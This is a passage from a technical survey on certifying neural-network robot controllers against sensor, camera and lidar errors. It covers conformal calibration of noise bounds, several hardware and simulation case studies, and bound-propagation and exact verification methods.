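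*Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a paper on a robot that balances on a ball, gives the general rule. With n recordings and a tolerated failure probability α, the bound is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This requires α ≥ 1/(n + 1), so a 99% bound needs at least 99 recordings. *Safe-Ballbot* applies the rule to predictions of where obstacles will move, separately for each future step. A guarantee for all N steps then requires a failure probability of α/N at each step. For 200 steps and an overall α of 1%, that would take at least 19,999 recordings.

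Keeping one score per episode avoids this problem, because the score covers every step. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) calibrate this way in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*. They note that this allows errors within an episode to depend on one another, since the whole episode counts as one sample.

Channels with different units need a common scale. The engineer can divide each channel's error by a reference size, such as the error's standard deviation in separate recordings, and score the episode by the largest ratio. With reference sizes of 0.1 degrees and 0.4 degrees per second, a largest ratio of 4.6 gives bounds of 0.46 degrees and 1.84 degrees per second, and the 99% applies to both bounds together. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calibrates a learned model of motion. It chooses these reference sizes by optimisation to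 get tighter bounds, and takes the scores from held-out data.

The 99% is an average over possible sets of recordings, and a particular set may contain no bad episodes. If the episodes are independent, there is a 37% chance (0.99^99) that the bound will cover less than 99% of future episodes, and a 5% chance that it will cover less than 97%. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident of covering at least 99% needs 299 recordings. Even then, 1% of episodes is a lot for a machine that runs continuously. A thousand four-second episodes take 67 minutes, and about ten of them could contain an error beyond the bound.

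### When the next episode differs from the recordings

Exchangeability fails if the conditions of use differ systematically from those of the recordings, for example because the weather is colder or someone has replaced the sensor. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, measured the effect of one such change on a real quadcopter. They trained a network to take the quadcopter's camera-based estimate of a landing pad's position and return a region that should contain the true position. With the camera settings from training, the region missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements. When they lengthened the camera's image buffer, which delayed the images, the miss rate rose to 0.93% for a buffer of two images and 11.05% for a buffer of five. At 60 images per second, the four extra images add at most 67 milliseconds of delay, and a routine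 software update could add as much.

Changing the controller can also break exchangeability. Errors caused by delay depend on how fast the machine moves, and a new controller may move it faster. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges this problem in its own method, which collects calibration data under one switching rule and deploys another.

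Setting the noise bound can become circular, because the bound may influence how the controller behaves, which can in turn change the sensor error. Jahanshahi and Chen record their calibration episodes with the controller they will deploy, and repeat the calibration until the bound stops changing. In their simulated example, the control input has no effect on the estimation error, so repeating the calibration made no difference. In general, an engineer who retrains a controller to tolerate a given ε has to record sensor data again with the new controller running.

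### What a state estimator does to the error

Many controllers receive an estimate of the state instead of raw readings. The standard estimator, the Kalman filter, predicts the state at each step from a model of the motion, then shifts the prediction part of the way towards the new reading. For these controllers, ε has to bound the error in the estimate.

Take a simple filter for the lean that always moves a tenth of the way. If the model is exact and the sensor's error at step t is nₜ, the estimate's error is

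eₜ = 0.9·eₜ₋₁ + 0.1·nₜ.

If sensor errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.25 degrees, the error in the estimate settles at a standard deviation of 0.057 degrees. Successive errors in the estimate have a correlation of 0.9, and those ten steps apart still have a correlation of 0.35. The controller therefore receives smaller errors than the sensor produces, but they push it in the same direction for many steps in a row.

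A constant sensor bias passes into the estimate in full, because e = n solves the equation. Errors in the model add to it. If the prediction is off by 0.02 degrees in the same direction at every step, perhaps because of a steady wind, the estimate ends up off by another 0.18 degrees, and the sensor's datasheet includes none of these errors.

Calibrating on purely random simulated errors leaves out any constant bias. Jahanshahi and Chen's simulated vehicle measures two position coordinates, each with an error of up to 0.1. From 500 simulated episodes with random errors, they obtained a 95% bound of 0.0742 on the combined error of the estimated position and velocity. But a constant misreading of 0.1 in both coordinates is within the sensor's stated limits, and their estimator would not reduce it, so the resulting error would be 0.14. Calibrating on a real machine would include that machine's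 actual bias.

A Kalman filter also calculates a covariance, which describes the expected size of its errors. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) uses this covariance as a changing error bound for a tracked robot driving on a raised platform. This avoids a separate calibration, but the covariance's accuracy depends on the noise figures and model that the designer gave the filter.

*Lies We Can Trust* (2025) compared such calculated uncertainties with how robots moved. Each method had to give a region that would contain the result of a robot's movement in 90% of trials. In simulation, the region from a version of the Kalman filter contained the result in 78.7% of trials. In 4,511 trials on a real robot, the regions from uncalibrated methods contained it between 70.6% and 87.4% of the time, and those from conformal methods between 90.4% and 91.8%. These figures concern uncertainty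 about motion, but the same correction works for state estimates. The engineer can divide each error by the standard deviation that the filter calculates and calibrate the ratio.

### Checking the bound and reporting the match

The engineer should then check the bound on recordings that were not used to set it. The engineer should hold back whole recordings for this check, because neighbouring readings have nearly the same bias and drift. Splitting single readings at random would put nearly identical errors in the data used to set the bound and the data used to check it.

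*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) measures the fraction of samples whose error satisfies the assumed bound, and calculates in advance how many samples the check needs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent samples are enough to be 95% confident that the true fraction is at most one percentage point below the measured one. A log recording 50 readings per second reaches 15,000 in five minutes, but five minutes is too short because those readings are far from independent.

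A bound that covers nearly all individual readings can still be exceeded in many episodes. Lin and colleagues proved a simulated taxiing aircraft safe for error bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors in their test data. At 99.68% coverage, the chance that 200 independent readings all stay within the bound is 53%. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) describes bounds that exclude the worst 1% of samples as outliers. At 99% coverage, the same chance is 13%. Removing outliers is justified if the reference instrument caused them, but not if the sensor did, because the controller will encounter such errors in operation.

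To compare the errors with a certificate, the engineer checks each step of the held-out log. The reference gives the true state, and the certified radius at that state should be at least as large as the measured error. An angle error of 0.2 degrees is well inside the noise bound of 0.5 degrees. The invented controller's certificate covers that error at a lean of 1 degree, where the radius was 1.07 degrees, but not at a lean of 3 degrees, where the radius was 0.14 degrees.

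Suppose the log has 50 episodes of 200 steps, and the error exceeds the certified radius at ten of the 10,000 steps. The certificate then covers 99.9% of the steps. If all ten steps belong to one episode, it covers 98% of the episodes from start to finish, but if they belong to ten different episodes, it covers only 80%. The report should give the percentages of both steps and episodes covered, along with the tolerance and the recording conditions. *Feedback Completion Certificates for Repeated Dwell Tasks with Time Windows* (2026) applies the stricter, whole-episode criterion to the errors of a quadrotor model. It counts a run as guaranteed only if every logged error is within the limits the proof assumed, 8 millimetres in position and 2.5 centimetres per second in velocity.

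Few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare a noise bound with sensor error measured on hardware. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) plots a conformal bound against error on a real robot arm, but for disturbance estimates rather than sensor readings. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) check their controllers statistically in simulation before running them on a physical cart-pole and quadrotor. They note that conclusions from such simulation tests depend strongly on how representative the sampled conditions are.

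Rober and colleagues come closest. They measured the Go2's drift and set an error bound to cover both that drift and a 15-centimetre sideways offset they added on purpose. They compared two safety filters, programs that correct a robot's commands near obstacles, in ten trials each. The robot hit an obstacle in three trials with the filter that ignored estimation error and in none with the filter that used the bound. But they do not report how often the error stayed within the bound. Their learned filter also has no formal guarantee, so there is no certified radius to compare with the measured error.

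## Camera and lidar error

The balancing controller reads an angle and a rate, and a separate noise bound on each describes the errors well. A colour camera with 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 channels. Most verifiers accept a noise bound on each pixel, but such bounds describe camera errors poorly.

Suppose a camera films a white pole, 4 pixels wide and 50 tall, against a black background. If the camera slips so that the pole appears one pixel further right, 50 pixels along the pole's left edge turn from white to black and 50 along its right edge turn from black to white. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error is 1 in those 100 pixels and 0 elsewhere. A noise bound of 2/255 per pixel excludes this picture. A bound of 1 includes it, but also every other picture of that size, such as one of a leaning pole, so no useful controller could pass.

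A one-pixel shift in the image is small. The camera tested by Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, has a focal length of 533 pixels, so turning it by one degree moves the centre of its picture by about 9 pixels. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, also object that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, and that a per-pixel bound wide enough to cover this change proves nothing.

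Changes in lighting cause the opposite problem, because a per-pixel bound can make a harmless error look serious. A controller might multiply 5,000 pixels by 0.002 and another 5,000 by −0.002, then add the results. If the whole picture brightens by 0.05, the changes from the two halves cancel and the output stays the same. But a per-pixel bound of 0.05 lets each pixel vary independently, so it allows the output to change by as much as 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 1.

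Lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance along each of many beams, has a similar problem. Suppose a wall runs half a metre to one side of a car and the scanner is mounted one degree crooked. A beam that should meet the wall at 10 degrees meets it at 9, and its reading rises from 2.88 to 3.20 metres. The reading of the beam that points straight at the wall changes by less than a tenth of a millimetre. A single error bound for all beams would have to be at least 32 centimetres, which is far larger than the second beam's error.

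Shiny surfaces cause larger errors. When they deflected the racing car's beams in *Case Study*, a wall one metre away could read as 5 metres, the maximum range. If every beam may fail this way, the controller could be receiving no information at all. It is more realistic to assume that a few beams fail at once, but five failures among 21 beams can occur in 20,349 combinations. If the five are always neighbours, only 17 combinations remain, so it is worth finding out how the failures cluster.

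### Varying the camera instead of the pixels

A camera slip has at most six parameters, three for position and three for orientation. An engineer can bound these and calculate which images could result.

For example, a row of pixels might be white (1) up to pixel 10 and black (0) from pixel 11 onwards. A camera movement shifts the picture to the right by s pixels, where s is between 0 and 2. The usual rule for fractional shifts is to blend neighbouring pixels in proportion, so pixel 11 has the value min(s, 1) and pixel 12 has the value max(0, s − 1).

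The crudest description lets both pixels be anywhere between 0 and 1. For a controller that responds to pixel 12 minus pixel 11, this gives a range from −1 to 1. But the upper half of that range requires pixel 12 to be brighter than pixel 11, which no shift produces. Bounds that are linear in s avoid this:

s/2 ≤ pixel 11 ≤ s/2 + 1/2

s/2 − 1/2 ≤ pixel 12 ≤ s/2

The bounds on both pixels depend on the same camera movement, so when the controller subtracts one pixel from the other, the s/2 terms cancel and leave the exact range, from −1 to 0.

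*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) explains how an earlier method, DeepG, finds such lines for rotations and other movements of a picture. DeepG first tries a few values of the parameter and fits the closest line that stays on the correct side of the results. For the upper bound on pixel 11, trying s = 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 gives the line 0.25 + 0.5s. This line is not yet a valid bound, because at s = 1 it gives 0.75 and the pixel's value is 1.

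DeepG then calculates a Lipschitz constant, here 0.5, for the gap between line and pixel. This constant and the gap at the middle of an interval together bound the gap throughout the interval. With the whole range as one interval, raising the line by 0.75 is enough. Splitting the range into twenty intervals reduces the necessary rise to 0.25, which gives the line s/2 + 1/2 used above.

DeepG repeats the third step, splitting the worst interval each time. Cohen and colleagues replace this search with a fixed calculation that a graphics processor can do for many pixels at once, and report speedups of up to 526 times. They want to use it for networks that detect runways during landing. The speed makes it easier to split the range of angles into smaller ranges, which also tightens the bounds. Yang, Laurel and colleagues had already checked a driving network against such movements in *Provable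 Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), using a fast verifier they built for use during training.

Rotating a flat image reproduces the effect of a camera rolling about its line of sight, but not of one moving sideways, which shifts near objects more than far ones. With a focal length of 533 pixels, moving the camera one centimetre sideways shifts an object one metre away by 5.3 pixels and an object ten metres away by 0.5 pixels. Calculating the effect of sideways movement therefore requires a model of the scene. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses the geometry of a perspective camera to express the image of a runway as a function of the aircraft's position. It joins this function to the controller's network, so a verifier can check a range of positions as an ordinary query.

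For scenes with no simple geometry, a second network can learn to generate the camera image from the state, as in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025). The proof then covers the generated images, and it applies to the real camera only to the extent that they match real ones. In that paper, a wide range of states produced a wide range of images and loose bounds on the action, so the method splits the range of states.

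### Bounding the error in a reported position

In many vehicles, one network estimates a position or distance from the camera image, and a separate controller acts on that estimate. The engineer can then bound the error in the estimate and ignore the pixels when analysing the controller. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) set out this approach in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* but demonstrated its two halves separately. They computed error bounds for a network that read handwritten digits and used a simulated electric motor for the control problem. They also assumed that the vision network makes no error on a clean image.

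The cruise-control example in the later paper by Wang and colleagues combines the halves and drops that assumption. A simulated car follows another and estimates the distance from pictures of 24 by 48 pixels. On the clean pictures in the dataset, the network's estimate was off by at most 0.0730. The verifier proves that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most another 0.0568. These add up to 0.1298, and a separate analysis of the control loop shows that the car stays safe for errors up to 0.14.

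The authors chose the 2/255, and the 0.0730 is the largest error in a set of simulated pictures, so neither part came from a real camera. The error on a new picture could be larger, and a clean estimate that was off by 0.084 would break the argument. The authors also ran the simulated car with deliberately damaging pixel errors. At 2/255, the distance error never exceeded 0.14 in more than 1,000 minutes. At 5/255, it sometimes did, though the car stayed safe. At 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached unsafe states.

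A single error bound for all positions is often too loose for some of them. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) simulated 4,000 runs of a small racing car that estimates its position from lidar. Most of the error occurred near the corner, so a bound that covers the corner is far too large for the straight. They divided the track into regions and used conformal calibration to give each its own bound.

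The second example is a car that climbs a hill using camera images. The researchers split the car's positions into seven regions. The resulting sets of possible states were 21% smaller in total than the best result from time-varying bounds, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. The errors in both examples were measured, but in a simulator, and the researchers deliberately blurred the images in the hill example.

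Ladner and colleagues do without the vision network. Their method needs a target of known shape, such as a road sign. It divides the possible camera poses (positions and directions) into boxes, calculates in advance which pixels the target could appear in from each box, and discards the boxes that don't match the image. It then shrinks the remaining boxes using the target's corners.

The test used 138 real pictures from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness, while a motion-capture system recorded the true poses. The region of poses that the method computed contained the true pose every time. On average, it filled 5.5% of the range of poses considered, or 1.2% after basic noise removal. The noise bound limits how many pixels can be wrong, but not how wrong each one can be. The bound was set from the recordings at 1% of the picture, or 3,072 pixels, which makes it one of the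 few measured bounds in the field. The guarantee also requires that noise never erases the target's edges. The method takes 2 to 3 seconds per picture, which is still too slow to balance a pole.

### Verified racing cars in a real hallway

The controllers in *Case Study* steer a one-tenth-scale car around a right-angled turn in a hallway. Each is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units, trained by reinforcement learning to turn lidar distances into a steering angle. The lidar scanner has 1,081 beams, but each controller uses 21, 41 or 61.

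The lidar model gives each beam's length as a function of the car's position and heading and the positions of the walls. The verifier Verisig then had to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide, stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. If a beam could hit either of two walls, Verisig had to follow both possibilities. It succeeded for ten of the twelve controllers with 21 beams. It finished neither of the two controllers with 41 beams, though for one of them only two of 100 cases ran out of time. It finished none with 61 beams.

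These proofs assumed zero lidar error, since the formula gives each distance exactly. The authors later measured the real error with the car standing still. More than 90% of the beams that had not been deflected were within 5 centimetres of the formula's distances. The proofs did not use this figure, and it excludes the deflected beams.

They then drove each 21-beam controller ten times in a real hallway with most of the shiny surfaces covered, and ten times with those surfaces uncovered. The two training methods are DDPG and TD3, a refinement of DDPG.

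| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 6 verified, trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| 4 verified, trained with DDPG | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| 2 not verified, trained with DDPG | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The verified controllers completed 90 of 100 runs safely with the surfaces covered and 64 of 100 with them uncovered. The authors attribute the crashes in the covered hallway to lidar faults that they could not eliminate. They conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the real hallway resembles the model. The covered runs support the accuracy of the model, but they do not show that verified controllers are safer than unverified ones, because the two unverified controllers did at least as well. In the uncovered hallway, the training method made a much larger difference than verification did.

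Simulation reproduced the pattern. With five random beams removed near the turn, two of the DDPG controllers stayed safe in 24% and 51% of runs, and two of the TD3 controllers in 75% and 83%. A proof that included missing beams might therefore have distinguished the controllers. But the researchers could not train a controller that tolerated the missing beams, so probably none could have been proved safe under those conditions.

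### Automated parking under lidar noise

Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, studied a network that parks a simulated full-size car. The network receives 61 lidar distances and some vehicle signals from the five latest time steps, and sets the throttle, brake, steering and gear direction. They picked three moments from successful parking runs when a wrong move could cause a collision. For each moment, they defined two dangerous outputs, such as nearly full throttle with a hard left turn, and used the verifier Marabou to check whether the network could produce them.

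With clean readings, Marabou returned "no" in all six cases. Each case fixes every input at its recorded value, so the network has only one possible output, and running it once per case would have been enough to get the same answer.

The noise tests also check one input at a time. The authors added random noise to the lidar readings, ran Marabou on 1,000 noisy versions at each noise level, and counted the dangerous outputs. They used bell-curve noise and a second kind that replaces some readings completely, as rain or a failed beam might. In one case with bell-curve noise, 11% of the noisy inputs led to the dangerous output. Even if none had, the test would show only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of inputs with noise from the same distribution lead to it. The authors leave verifying whole ranges of inputs to future work.

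As the noise grew, the share of dangerous outputs usually rose and then fell, because the network increasingly kept the car still. Standing still is reasonable in a car park, where a driver can take over, but the later fall in that share is not evidence that the network copes with noise. The authors chose the noise levels rather than measuring them on a scanner. Some were extreme, with a standard deviation above 1 for readings scaled between −1 and 1.

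### Balancing from pictures

Estornell and colleagues apply the geometric approach to a whole control loop. Their controllers receive pictures of three standard simulated tasks: the cart-pole, a pendulum, and Acrobot (a two-link arm).

Moving or rotating the whole picture would not work for Acrobot, because its links move differently. The authors therefore cut the scene into objects. The first link's angle determines how that link rotates in the picture. The second link rotates by its own angle and also moves with the end of the first. Given a range for each angle, DeepG calculates linear bounds for every pixel of each object, and for a mask α that records how much of the pixel the object covers. The final pixel is

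α × object + (1 − α) × background,

with further objects layered on top in the same way. Bound propagation then carries the pixel bounds through the controller to give a range of actions, and a model of the physics turns these into a range of next states.

The method produced useful ranges for several steps with pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. For the cart-pole and Acrobot, earlier methods reportedly could not do this even for one step. The ranges loosened over time, and for Acrobot they loosened faster with larger pictures. That may be because larger pictures are harder to bound, or because the controllers trained on them behave more erratically. Bounding the cart-pole's picture for one step took 17 seconds at the largest size, so bounding one second of balancing (50 steps) would take about 14 minutes.

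The authors chose the ranges of starting states and ran all the experiments in simulation. The uncertainty is about where the cart and pole are, and the camera is assumed to be perfect. A misaligned camera could be added as another parameter, but the experiments do not include one. The authors acknowledge that a real camera would need a further guarantee linking it to the simulated pictures.

### A robot arm with a shifted camera

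Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do vary the camera's position and angle in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*. Their controllers move a simulated robot arm that has to put a bowl in a drawer and close the drawer. Each controller computes a block of ten future actions from the images of two cameras. The researchers rotate one of the cameras by up to 1 degree about each of three axes and shift it by up to 1 millimetre along each.

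The picture passes through a large fixed network, a layer that reduces the result to 32 numbers, and then a small network that outputs the actions. Computing guaranteed bounds through the large network would be slow, and the bounds would be too loose to use, so the main result is statistical.

For each of 200 starting situations, the authors drew one camera offset uniformly at random within the limits. They recorded the largest difference the offset made to the controller's actions, excluding the gripper, across 16 stored moments. By conformal calibration, the second-largest of these 200 differences bounds the difference in a new situation with probability at least 99%. The bound was 0.191 action units (the median of three training runs) for a controller with ordinary training and 0.111 for one trained to keep its range of actions small. In 100 further situations, the bounds held 99 or 100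 times.

The 99% applies to a new situation and a new random offset together, not to every offset within the limits. The chance that all six parts of a random offset fall in the outer tenth of their ranges is one in a million, so 200 draws give almost no evidence about such extreme positions. A real camera that has slipped keeps the same offset from one episode to the next, and the 99% claim would still be true if 1% of cameras exceeded the bound in every episode.

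The stored moments came from earlier runs of two reference controllers, so the score does not reflect how changing one action would change the next picture. A separate test covers that effect by counting completed tasks.

They also calculated guaranteed bounds, but only for the small network. They let each of the 32 numbers vary by 0.24, a figure taken from the changes caused by simulated camera offsets. For the specially trained controllers, the guaranteed range of actions was typically about 16 times as large as the biggest deviation an attack could find. For the others, it was more than 500 times as large. The 0.24 was large enough for 76 to 100 of the 100 test situations, depending on the training run, so even the tighter bounds do not cover every permitted camera offset.

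The authors chose the limits of 1 degree and 1 millimetre. They cite loose mountings and heat as reasons cameras shift, but did not measure how far a camera on a working robot moves.

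## Computing a certified bound on the controller's output

In the robot-arm experiments, the guaranteed range of actions was many times as large as the biggest deviation an attack could find. Attacks may have missed some larger deviations, but a good part of the gap probably comes from the calculation overestimating the range. Methods for bounding a network's output differ in how much they overestimate, and tighter bounds generally take more computing time.

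A controller with a single reading is enough to compare the methods. Let

u = ReLU(y) − 0.5y,

where the true value of y is 0 and the noise bound is 0.1, so the controller may receive anything from −0.1 to 0.1. For negative y, the ReLU gives 0 and u is −0.5y. For positive y, u is y − 0.5y = 0.5y. The output is therefore half the absolute value of y. It ranges from 0 to 0.05, and the action deviation is 0.05. A verifier doesn't simplify the formula like this. It works through the network one operation at a time, and can lose information at each one.

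### Interval arithmetic

The method that needs the least computation replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower limits to the sum of their upper limits. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the limits, and a ReLU acts on each limit separately. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

In the example, ReLU(y) lies between 0 and 0.1, and −0.5y lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Adding these intervals gives a range of −0.05 to 0.15, four times as wide as the true one. To reach 0.15, y would have to be 0.1 in the first term and −0.1 in the second. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it bounds each term separately, although both depend on the same reading.

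The result also depends on how the function is written. The formula 0.5·ReLU(y) + 0.5·ReLU(−y) gives the same output as the previous formula for every y, but interval arithmetic returns a range of 0 to 0.1 for it.

Errors grow from layer to layer. Suppose the next layer computes v = 0.2 − 2u and applies another ReLU. The true range of v is 0.1 to 0.2, so this second unit is always on. But the computed interval for v is −0.1 to 0.3, which does not establish whether the unit is on or off. The unit's output interval, 0 to 0.3, is also too wide.

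### Linear bounds, computed backwards

Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence on y by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. Call the limits on a unit's input l and h. If h is at most 0, the unit always returns 0, and if l is at least 0, it returns its input unchanged. Neither case needs an approximation. In the remaining case, with l < 0 < h, two lines enclose the ReLU:

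αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ h(y − l)/(h − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is free.

With l = −0.1 and h = 0.1, the upper line is 0.5y + 0.05. Subtracting 0.5y gives u ≤ 0.05, which is exact. The lower line gives u ≥ (α − 0.5)y. The lower limit is −0.05 with either α = 0 or α = 1. With α = 0.5, the terms in y cancel and the lower limit rises to 0, so the computed range of 0 to 0.05 is exact.

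The slope doesn't affect the bound on the action deviation here, since both ranges keep u within 0.05 of its value at y = 0. It would matter for a property such as "u is never negative", which the verifier could prove with α = 0.5 but not with α = 0.

In a deeper network, the calculation starts at the output and substitutes its way back to the input. To find a lower limit on v = 0.2 − 2u, the verifier first writes it as 0.2 − 2·ReLU(y) + y. The ReLU has a negative coefficient, so a lower limit on v needs the upper line:

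v ≥ 0.2 − 2(0.5y + 0.05) + y = 0.1.

This is exact, and it proves the following unit is always on. Li and colleagues describe the same procedure for any number of layers. To compute a lower limit, the verifier uses the lower line where a coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative. When only the inputs remain, the verifier sets each input to whichever end of its range gives the lowest value.

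Drawing the lines requires limits on every unit's input. Li and colleagues get these limits by running the same backward calculation for each unit, treating it as the network's output. They compare the running time of one such calculation to that of computing a gradient, which training does many times.

The verifier can also search for good slopes. In the example, the lower bound is −0.1·|α − 0.5|, so gradient ascent from α = 0 moves α towards 0.5. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early makes the bound looser but never invalid.

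### Splitting the input range

If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier can use branch and bound, which cuts the input range into pieces and bounds each one separately. Here the unit is off for y between −0.1 and 0, where u = −0.5y, and on for y between 0 and 0.1, where u = 0.5y. Both formulas are linear, so splitting at zero makes the linear bound exact whatever the slope α was.

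Interval arithmetic gains less from the same split. It becomes exact on the left half, but still returns −0.05 to 0.1 on the right half. Proving that u never falls below −0.001 requires repeatedly halving the piece next to zero until there are eight pieces in all. Interval arithmetic can never prove that u is at least 0, because its lower limit for a piece from 0 to b is always −b/2.

The general procedure keeps a list of boxes that still need a proof. It bounds the output on each box, removes the boxes where the bound proves the property, and cuts the others in two. When the list is empty, the proof is complete. Li and colleagues process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

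How much the bound improves when the verifier cuts a box in two depends on which side it cuts. For the balancing controller from earlier at a lean of 3 degrees, the angle reading lies between 2.5 and 3.5 and the rate reading between −2 and 2. Under one simple rule, the verifier cuts the longest side, which here is the rate. This doesn't improve the bound, because the force is linear in the rate. Under a second rule, which Li and colleagues often prefer, the verifier multiplies each side's length by its coefficient in the linear bound and cuts the side with the largest product. With the lower slopes set to zero, the products are 1.7 for the angle and 0.4 for the rate, so the verifier cuts the angle at 3 degrees. This raises the guaranteed minimum force from 0.6 newtons to the true minimum of 2.3 newtons.

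Cutting every side of a box once gives 4 pieces for two inputs, 16 for four and about 2 × 10^18 for 61 lidar beams. So for controllers with many inputs, it usually makes more sense to split on whether a unit is on or off. α,β-CROWN can do this too, and the "β" part of its method includes the on-or-off condition in the linear bounds.

### Exact solvers and 3-SAT

An exact solver treats the choice between on and off as an unknown to solve for. One standard form is the mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns may take only the values 0 and 1. For the unit in the example, with output r and a switch s that is 0 or 1, the conditions are

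r ≥ 0, r ≥ y, r ≤ 0.1s and r ≤ y + 0.1(1 − s).

If s = 0, the constraints force r to be 0 and y to be at most 0. If s = 1, they force r to equal y. Under these constraints, the minimum and maximum of r − 0.5y are exactly 0 and 0.05.

If s may take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two conditions gives 2r ≤ y + 0.1, which is the upper line again. Linear bounds therefore amount to the exact problem with each switch allowed to take fractional values. They also help the exact solver, since a unit proved to be always on or always off needs no switch. The n units left undecided can have up to 2^n combinations of on and off.

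No known method avoids that growth in every case, because a verifier for ReLU networks can be used to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the problem is to find true and false values that satisfy them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause is false only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) equals 1 for those values and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. If a network has one such unit per clause and its first output is 1 minus their sum, that output reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

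Each input must also be restricted to 0 or 1. For each variable x, the network computes ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), which, for x from 0 to 1, is zero only at the two ends. A second output sums these terms. The formula can then be satisfied exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and so every problem in NP. The exact problem is also in NP, because once the on-or-off state of every unit is given, only a linear program remains, which is easy to solve.

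Verification can be hard in the worst case without being hard in practice. VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which organisers run submitted verifiers on hardware of equal cost, includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three of the seven verifiers solved all 100.

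### Lipschitz bounds from layer norms

Multiplying one number per layer gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For errors measured in the ∞-norm, that number is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the layer's weight matrix. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so it contributes a factor of 1.

In the example, the first layer sends y to the ReLU and also passes a copy around it, so each row has the single weight 1. The output weights are 1 and −0.5, whose absolute values sum to 1.5. The product of 1 and 1.5 is 1.5, so for noise of at most 0.1, the bound on the output change is 0.15. The function's true Lipschitz constant is 0.5. Writing the same function as 0.5·ReLU(y) + 0.5·ReLU(−y) reduces the product to 1 and the bound on the output change to 0.1.

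The bound is looser for the balancing controller. With its inputs measured in multiples of their noise bounds, the first layer has norm 0.7 and the output weights 1, 9 and −9 have norm 19, so the product bounds the deviation at 13.3 newtons. This is too high because the norm adds the magnitudes of the two large output weights, whose effects mostly cancel. The controller's true Lipschitz constant is 5.2 newtons per noise bound, and its largest deviation anywhere is 2.5 newtons. In deep networks the overestimates multiply, so a factor of two at each of six layers makes the bound 64 times too large.

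For a box of errors around one state, interval arithmetic is never looser than this product of layer norms, because it uses the weights of every row, while the product uses only the largest row in each layer. But a single calculation of the product covers every state and every noise bound. The product is most useful for networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant.

### Bounding the deviation over a region

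A regional query compares two copies of the controller. They form a single network with inputs x and δ and output

D = π(x + δ) − π(x).

Both copies receive the same x. The certificate for the region is a proof that D stays between −η and η.

For leans of up to 2.5 degrees and rates of up to 60 degrees per second in either direction, neither of the balancing controller's ReLUs switches on under the usual noise bounds, so both copies are linear. The terms in x cancel in the linear bound for D, leaving only the two error terms, and one pass gives the exact maximum deviation of 0.7 newtons.

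An engineer could instead bound the two copies separately and subtract. The force computed from the erroneous reading lies between −9.2 and 9.2 newtons, and the force from the exact reading lies between −8.5 and 8.5. Both ranges are exact, but their difference can be as large as 17.7 newtons, 25 times the true deviation, because subtracting the ranges allows the pole to lean left in one copy and right in the other. Interval arithmetic gives 17.7 newtons even if the query uses the same x for both copies, since it doesn't track which variables the two ranges share.

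Cutting the region into small pieces limits this loss. With pieces of 0.1 degrees by 1 degree per second, the separate bounds give 0.9 newtons, but the region has 6,000 such pieces.

Sharing x sometimes helps only after the range of x is split. For u = ReLU(y) − 0.5y, suppose the true reading x lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and the error is at most 0.01. The true deviation D is then at most 0.005 in size. Separate bounds put D between −0.05 and 0.055, and so does the shared linear bound, because there is no common slope to cancel. If the range of x is split at −0.01 and 0.01, the shared bound is exact on both outer pieces and gives −0.005 to 0.01 on the middle one. Separate bounds on the outer pieces still allow a deviation of 0.05.

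Li and colleagues also use a difference of the form f(x + δ) − f(x), but their f is one step of the whole control loop, and they aim to prove that neighbouring runs draw closer together.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

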